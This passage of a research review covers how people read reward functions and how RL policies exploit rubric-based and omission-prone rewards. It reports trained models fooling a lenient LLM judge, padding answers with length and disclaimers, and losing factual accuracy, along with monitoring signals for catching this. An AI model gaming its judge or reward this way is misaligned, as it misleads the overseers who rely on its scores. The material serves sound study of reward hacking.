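These improvements require someone to supply correct labels for a sample of episodes, which Parac and Ardon compare with the detectors' outputs to estimate error rates. They also require the probability of each event in each state, which comes from a language model that may be wrong. The update still treats each image as independent evidence. If the vision-language model mistakes the same poster for coffee in every frame, looking at it repeatedly can push the robot's belief towards "has coffee".

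## Whether people understand the rewards they read

Most claims that a reward is readable, including those about reward trees, come from the people who designed it. Other researchers have tested readers, mostly with game agents and small grid worlds, but they measured different abilities. Describing a reward means saying what increases it and which parts count most. Predicting what an agent trained on it will do is harder, because behaviour also depends on the environment. To find a fault, a reader has to compare the reward, or the agent's estimates of it, with what the designers wanted.

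### Splitting an agent's expectations into components

Many game rewards are sums of named parts, such as points for treasure and a penalty for crashing. Agents usually learn only from the total. For each action they estimate a Q-value, which is the return they can expect if they take that action now and follow their policy afterwards. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, trained agents to estimate a separate Q-value for each component c. These add up to the ordinary one:

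Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the components c

To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, they subtract the two sets of component values. Suppose a spacecraft near its landing pad can fire its main engine or do nothing, and has these (invented) estimates:

| Component | Fire engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed penalty | −4 | −12 | +8 |
| Closeness to the pad | 9 | 4 | +5 |
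| Crash penalty | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Fuel cost | −12 | −3 | −9 |
| Tilt penalty | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | −10 | −15 | +5 |

The agent fires the engine because that total is higher by 5. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the explanation by finding the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 10, so speed alone (8) is not enough, but speed and closeness together (13) are. They also list enough disadvantages to show why both advantages are needed. Fuel alone is enough here, because its 9 outweighs the 8 from speed. The reader sees three components instead of five.

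These numbers describe what the agent expects, which depends on its policy and learning algorithm as well as the reward. A strange value can therefore come from a fault in any of the three.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found several such faults by reading their own agents' values, without other participants. In a grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, an agent trained with an older algorithm called HRA stayed next to a treasure worth 15, repeatedly walking into a wall. Its values predicted extra gold from every action except taking the treasure, which would end the episode. HRA estimates each component as if the agent will pursue only that component from then on, so the estimates included gold that the agent never went to collect. Their own algorithm bases every component's estimate on the action with the highest total value, and an agent trained with it learned the best policy.

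In the spacecraft task, the team was surprised to find that even the agents that landed safely relied almost entirely on shaping rewards, such as those for speed and closeness to the pad. The penalty for crashing hardly affected their choices. Another agent had large positive estimates for reward components that can only be penalties, and the team traced this to the software that adjusts the network's weights. Nobody had planted either fault, and the team does not report correcting them.

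### Non-experts watching a game agent

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested component values on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and, at each of 14 decisions, predicted which object it would attack before seeing what it did.

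One group saw no added displays. A second also saw reward bars, a chart of the agent's Q-values for six reward components, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. A fourth saw both.

After the last decision, participants described how the agent made its choices, and the researchers graded their answers. People who had seen both displays scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005), but people who had seen only one did not. With the groups pooled, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than people who had not (p = 0.012).

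Reward bars and saliency maps did not reliably help people predict the agent's next move. Accuracy varied a lot from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. On three of the 14 decisions, people who had both displays did worst and people who had neither did best. Everyone who had only reward bars got the tenth decision wrong. Anderson and colleagues think these people needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

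Too much information may have been part of the problem. People who saw both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, also reports that the combined display took disproportionate mental effort.

The agent had a fault that was hard to see from its behaviour. It almost never attacked its own side, yet its estimates included large penalties for friendly fire, even for actions that attacked enemies. During training it had sometimes made random moves that hit friendly units, and its estimates still included the risk of such moves after they had stopped. Nobody had planted this fault, and the team explained it but does not report correcting it.

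Only eight participants mentioned the fault, and all eight had seen reward bars. This suggests that component values can reveal something that behaviour does not show, though most people who saw the bars did not mention the fault. The researchers had asked participants only to describe the agent, so some may have noticed the fault without mentioning it.

### Reading an agent's priorities

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments, one with a driving game (127 participants after screening) and one with Pac-Man (159). Some participants watched short videos of each agent, and others saw still images with reward bars. They then judged which of two reward components, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, the agent prioritized. Repeated for each pair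 of components, this task measured how well they could describe the agent's priorities.

Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both games. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who watched videos of it succeeded 18% to 26% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the scenes, while people with reward bars succeeded 44% to 55% of the time. Ratings of confidence and satisfaction showed no matching improvement, so asking people whether they understand a reward is a poor substitute for testing them.

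The bars had an advantage in this test because they show something close to the answer. In Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, the same kind of information the bars display. They acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well.

Their Pac-Man agents also show why describing a reward can be easier than predicting behaviour. The game's reward was 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost. The agent trained on these rewards focused on normal pills because the maze contains so many, though someone who read only the numbers might expect it to hunt ghosts.

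### How much of a reward to show

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes testing separately whether people know which features matter to a reward and how much, and whether they can choose or demonstrate the behaviour it favours. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), gives statistical support for this split. People's results on four such measures fell into two groups, one about features and weights and the other about behaviour.

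Sanneman and Shah then compared ways of explaining a reward in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). The more features a reward had, the less well people understood it and the higher the workload they reported. Showing them the reward function directly worked well for simple and complex rewards, but people needed more effort to process full or nearly full information. The best alternative was to use abstractions, which combine several features into one. With complex rewards, abstractions were associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

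An abstraction can also hide the differences that matter. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, measured this with a five-by-five grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. Participants saw a simplified map that merged the squares into at most eight regions. They ranked features by importance and drew the best path they could find from a start square to a goal. The score for the path was

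score = 1 − (best reward − participant's reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

If the best path earns 4, the worst earns −2 and the participant's earns 2.5, the score is 0.75.

The team analysed the answers of 45 of the 51 people who took part. Its measure of a map's distortion was the average squared error when someone predicts each square's reward from its region. These are the rank correlations for two grids, one with random rewards and one whose rewards fell steadily with distance from a single square:

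| | Random rewards | Steadily falling rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and ranking score | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Distortion and path score | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Map complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

Understanding was clearly worse when maps were less accurate. But the strong link between map accuracy and correct ranking is partly a result of the study's design, because nobody can correctly rank two squares that the map merges into one region.

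In a second experiment, 47 people collected coloured samples whose reward depended on how much blue they contained. More accurate maps again went with better rankings, but they did not significantly improve the paths. Sanneman and colleagues point to the more complicated pictures in this task as a possible reason. People could evidently learn something about which colours were valuable without being able to use it to plan a good path.

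### Checking formal specifications

Reward machines and temporal logic specify a task in precise notation, which should make faults easier to find. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with signal temporal logic, which can express rules about measurements and time limits, such as "stay more than two squares from the opponent for the next ten steps". They asked 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, to decide whether each of several specifications would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag on a grid.

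Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would average 50% if every question were yes-or-no. Familiarity with formal methods and level of education both significantly affected accuracy.

People also tended to approve the specifications. This made them more accurate on valid ones and less accurate on invalid ones, which a safety check is meant to catch. This experiment tests fault-finding more directly than the others, and its result is discouraging. Siu and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the belief that formal specifications are inherently easy for people to validate.

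In Greenman and colleagues' study of linear temporal logic, *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), participants made many more errors when translating English into formulas than on the other types of question. The translation questions test whether people can write a specification, which an engineer has to do before anyone can read it.

People can write a correct formula and still misunderstand it. In this logic, "x until y" already requires y to happen eventually. Someone who writes "x until y, and eventually y" has added a redundant second part, probably because they believe "x until y" allows y never to happen. Some participants normally worked with software that checks what a formula means but were told not to use it for that, so they might make fewer errors in practice.

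Neither experiment tested reward-machine diagrams, and it is unclear how far the results apply to them. Diagrams don't use operators such as "until", so misconceptions about those operators matter less. They still matter if an engineer writes a formula and software translates it into a reward machine, because the machine will reproduce any mistake in the formula.

A diagram makes a given run easy to follow, but checking the diagram still requires thinking about runs that nobody has pointed out. The faulty coffee machine returns to the "has coffee" state after a delivery. Its delivery arrow correctly gives a reward of 1, and the mistake becomes obvious only when the reader asks what the robot can do next. A person inclined to approve a formula may be just as inclined to approve a diagram. Researchers could test this by showing the same specifications to two groups, one as formulas and the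 other as diagrams, with faults in half of them.

### Developers debugging their own rewards

Developers know their task and can change the reward, so they may find faults that other readers miss. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022) adapted a common training algorithm, soft actor-critic, to estimate a separate value for each reward component, and it performed about as well as the original. They show several ways to use these estimates to find and fix problems in the design of agents and environments. This is evidence that component values can help developers find faults, but it comes from the people who built the tool, so we can't tell from it how often other developers would find the same problems.

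Without such tools, developers often judge a reward by the policy it produces. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports what researchers said when asked how they had designed their rewards for self-driving. In all eight cases where they described the process, they had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or attributes by trial and error until the trained policy was satisfactory. Readers of the published work would have struggled to check these rewards, because only one of the ten papers examined thoroughly described the reward function, discount factor, conditions for ending an episode and time step length.

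Booth, Knox and colleagues examined this way of working in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), whose subtitle names two errors, overfitting and invalid task specifications. Trial and error could plausibly lead to both. A developer who adjusts the weights until one algorithm learns well may end up with a reward that suits only that algorithm. The reward may also be wrong even though the policy looks good, for example if a behaviour the developer would reject earns a higher return but the algorithm has not found it yet.

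*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which cites Booth and colleagues, proposes checking a reward by measuring how well a person's preferences between sets of trajectories agree with the preferences the reward implies. The person judges only behaviour and doesn't have to read the formula, which suits people who can't predict what a formula will lead to. But the check can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

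### Readers of language-model rewards

None of these experiments used a reward for language models, and those rewards usually have more components. Anderson and colleagues showed participants six reward bars per action, whereas ArmoRM has 19 attributes with weights that change from prompt to prompt, and the reward that Gaebler and colleagues fitted has 89 criteria. But most people have more experience judging answers than judging an unfamiliar game, so they might more easily notice that something is wrong.

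An experiment could show people pairs of responses, with or without each attribute's contribution to the reward. Participants would say which attributes mattered most, then predict which of two new responses would score higher. To test whether participants can find faults, researchers could add a length bonus to some of the rewards and ask them to identify the faulty ones.

Another test is whether reading a reward helps people repair it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a way to measure this with a real robot arm. In one condition, the robot names the features that its learned reward leaves uncertain, and in another it only acts on that reward. Each participant then demonstrates the task. The researchers train a new reward on the demonstrations and use the true reward to score the behaviour that the new one selects. With language models, people could correct preference labels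 or write new criteria instead of moving a robot arm.

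## What happens when a policy is trained against a readable reward

A person who reads a reward can object to a part that looks wrong, but will find it harder to notice a missing part or to tell from a criterion's wording when its judge will make mistakes. Training can exploit both weaknesses because it reinforces whatever raises the score. Gaebler and colleagues limited this pressure by training on responses picked from a fixed set, but in reinforcement learning the policy keeps generating new responses, including some that the criteria's writers didn't anticipate.

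### Leaving out one attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that a reward can do harm merely by omitting something people value. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People value L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- Resources are limited. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute, so gains in some attributes eventually come at the expense of others.
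- Each attribute has a floor, below which it cannot fall.
- The reward rises with each of J listed attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest.
- The agent keeps raising the reward until it approaches the highest possible value.

The reward measures the listed attributes perfectly, so any harm comes from the omission alone.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could earn more reward by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a listed attribute.

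Driving an unlisted attribute to its floor may be harmless if the floor is tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which people's total utility falls below any given level. A large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad, and at least one unlisted attribute must have a low enough floor. The loss is therefore unlimited only if an unlisted attribute can fall without limit.

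For example, suppose people want answers to be complete, well formatted and accurate, and an attribute at level s is worth 1 − 2^(−s) to them, so each extra point adds half as much value as the one before. The three levels can add up to at most 6. The reward uses the same formula for completeness and formatting but leaves out accuracy.

| Completeness | Formatting | Accuracy | Reward | Value to people |
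|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 1.88 | −1.13 |
| 5 | 5 | −4 | 1.94 | −13.06 |

Training helps at first because accuracy starts higher than it needs to be. After that, each step adds less reward and does more damage. If accuracy could not fall below 2, training would end in the second row, the best state available, but with a floor of −4 it ends in the last row.

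Training runs usually penalise drift from the starting model and stop well before the reward reaches its maximum. Attributes also don't always compete. For example, removing a false sentence makes an answer both shorter and more accurate. The theorem describes the limit, and only experiments can show how close an ordinary training run gets to it.

### Fooling the judge of a criterion

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on written criteria and measured how much of the improvement was real. Each medical or science question had its own weighted list of criteria. A language model judged whether an answer met each one, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The main policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, trained for five passes over either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions.

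The team used two judges in separate runs. GPT-4o-mini is cheap and agreed with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of both. The panel then judged the trained policies' answers on the same criteria. Only the judge differed, so a gap between the two scores meant that the policy had earned credit that the panel did not give.

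Every 25 training steps, the team calculated the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same increase with GPT-4o-mini as the small one, so a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

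The policies benefited from loose grading that nobody had introduced deliberately. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. For example, one criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A loose judge might give full credit to an answer that mentions only the increase in plasma. In another 35%, the judge credited something that the answer implied but never stated, or a claim without its required explanation. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria, as Gaebler and colleagues did, might prevent some of these mistakes, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

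With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward was highest at or near the end of each run, so it did not show the medical policy's later decline on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but the loss calculated from its scores is 19%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

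### Exploiting a missing criterion

A more accurate judge can't help with a quality that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model. A panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without them.

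| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may be because about 90% of the weight in the lists of criteria rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, while less than 9% penalises errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble. During training, average length rose from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the share of disclaimer criteria that answers met rose from 26% to 60%. As in the example with three attributes, completeness improved while accuracy got worse.

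This evidence is limited because no people compared the answers and each setting had only one training run. The panel was also instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which may have favoured the original model. The link to the balance of the criteria is a correlation, since the team did not train on criteria with more penalties. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

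The two problems need different remedies. If a stronger judge rejects an answer on the same criteria, developers need a better judge or more precise wording. If the stronger judge accepts the answer but the answer loses a comparison made without the criteria, they probably need a new criterion. Reward machines have the same two problems. A detector that mistakes a poster for coffee is like a judge that has been fooled, and a machine with no event for spilled coffee is missing a criterion.

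### Penalising the fault that someone noticed

An engineer who saw answers nearly triple in length would probably add a length penalty. When Lamparth and colleagues trained policies with such a penalty, the policies became more confident and less accurate. At the highest penalty, stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.

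The team noticed the shift because it had measured confidence in the trained policies' answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the testers know the true reward. In their proof, the same corrected reward produces good or bad results depending on the policy's starting point, but the scores on the fixed responses are the same either way. Tests on the trained policy's own outputs can distinguish the two outcomes if they track the other features as well as the true reward. The team surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to make this distinction.

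### Stopping a surplus from paying for a failure

Even when the list includes every attribute, a plain sum of the scores lets a high score on one offset a failure on another. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) makes this objection and adds that a plain sum keeps rewarding gains on attributes that are already good enough.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each reward before adding it:

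u(x, y) = Σᵢ ln σ(rᵢ(x, y) − refᵢ(x))

Here σ is the logistic function, and refᵢ(x) is the reward of a response that is just good enough on attribute i for prompt x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(rᵢ − refᵢ) is the probability that a person would prefer the response to that reference on attribute i. If judgements of the attributes are independent, the sum is therefore the log of the probability that the response is good enough on every attribute.

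Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare two responses with these probabilities:

| | Helpful enough | Harmless enough | Plain sum | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced response | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | −0.21 |
| Lopsided response | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | −0.81 |

The plain sum, which adds rᵢ − refᵢ for each attribute, gives both responses the same score, while the transformed sum scores the balanced one higher. Raising the lopsided response's 0.99 to 0.999 would add 2.3 to its plain sum but only 0.009 to its transformed sum. A gain on one attribute can still make up for a loss on another as long as neither attribute is much better than its reference.

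The team tested this with reinforcement learning on a small PaLM 2 policy, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so some policies faced much stronger optimisation pressure than others. Policies trained only on the untransformed helpfulness reward overused lists, and those trained only on the untransformed harmlessness reward kept telling people to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Earlier work had reported both habits. The team confirmed the second by sorting the answers into topics, one of which consisted mostly of this advice. Both habits were much less common with transformed rewards.

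Policies trained on the plain weighted sum of both rewards tended to do well on one attribute and poorly on the other. The transformed sum gave more balanced results and beat the best weighted sum at every level of drift. A larger reward model scored these results, but it was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models, so it may share some of their biases. In a separate test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid function did not improve the results, and using the function with the same reference for every prompt made them worse.

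The transformed reward is still fairly readable, but its priorities depend on the reference levels instead of weights. If the reference level for helpfulness is low, further gains in helpfulness soon add little reward.

The transformation can't protect an attribute that isn't on the list. A transformed sum still rises with every listed attribute, so the theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply to it too. In the example with three attributes, the reward already had diminishing returns, and accuracy still collapsed.

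### Limits and new criteria

Another option is to set a limit for each attribute. As Wang, Nagpal and colleagues describe it, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) found a threshold for each separate reward and treated training as a constrained optimisation problem. Suppose a formatting score stops reflecting quality above 0.8. With a fixed weight, the policy would keep earning reward for more formatting, but a limit at 0.8 would remove that incentive. The right limit is hard to find because Moskovitz and colleagues' method relies on ground-truth evaluations, which are often expensive or unavailable when developers use a learned reward.

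Developers can also change the list of attributes during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a version of their model in which people regularly choose new attributes for the reward, always picking those where extra resources would do the most good. If the updates are frequent enough and the agent never wastes resources, each round makes people better off until the most important attributes matter equally. In the example, completeness and formatting are the right choice in the first row. In the second row, all three attributes matter equally, so the guarantee ends and the developer should stop.

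This requires people to know how much the unlisted attributes currently matter, which they may not. If the agent can waste resources, the only plan safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer only theory here. Mahmoud and colleagues propose new penalties and updated criteria as next steps but don't test them.

Other researchers try to make a list harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores each training step on a random part of the list, so the policy can't easily rely on a fixed template. If all criteria have equal weight and the random parts are the same size, the average score across the parts equals the score on the full list. A trick that works on the full list therefore still earns the same reward on average, though less predictably. Dropping criteria also doesn't add any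 that the list is missing.

### Watching the separate scores during training

Separate scores let developers plot each attribute during training and notice when one falls while the total rises. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment with reviewer questions, for example, the total nearly doubled while the evidence score fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues report a larger example from their medical policy. The last two columns show the weighted share of criteria that the answers met.

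| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains facts, disclaimers or style features | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids other unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| All criteria | 100% | 29.2% | 42.7% |

The total does not show the decline in the third row. That row includes criteria such as not inventing eligibility rules, so a developer who saw the decline would have had reason to check the answers for made-up content.

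The score in the row for errors rose by 2.9 points, which would have been falsely reassuring, because the panel's rating of factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 when the panel judged without the criteria. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no criterion doesn't count errors. One false claim is enough to fail it, so an answer with five gets the same score as an answer with one.

A chart also can't show a quality that isn't on the list, and its lines will be misleading if the policy has fooled the judge. Developers therefore need measurements that aren't part of the reward, such as a stronger judge's assessments of a sample of answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

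None of these studies shows that separate scores revealed reward hacking earlier than a single score would have. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated their separate scores from saved checkpoints and did not test whether they could be used as a warning. Their most promising warning sign was a single number. They put the criteria in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the criteria. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them.

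With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising. In the medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was smallest would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the training reward peaked. The method needs no second judge, but its benefit by this measure was modest.

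In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge, which lets them identify when hacking begins. They also explore using an AI agent to find that point in the training logs. Researchers could use this setting to compare how soon two monitors detect the hacking, one given only the total score and the other given every criterion's score. They would also have to count false alarms, because with 89 criteria, a test that wrongly flags 5% of unchanged scores would produce about four or five at every checkpoint.
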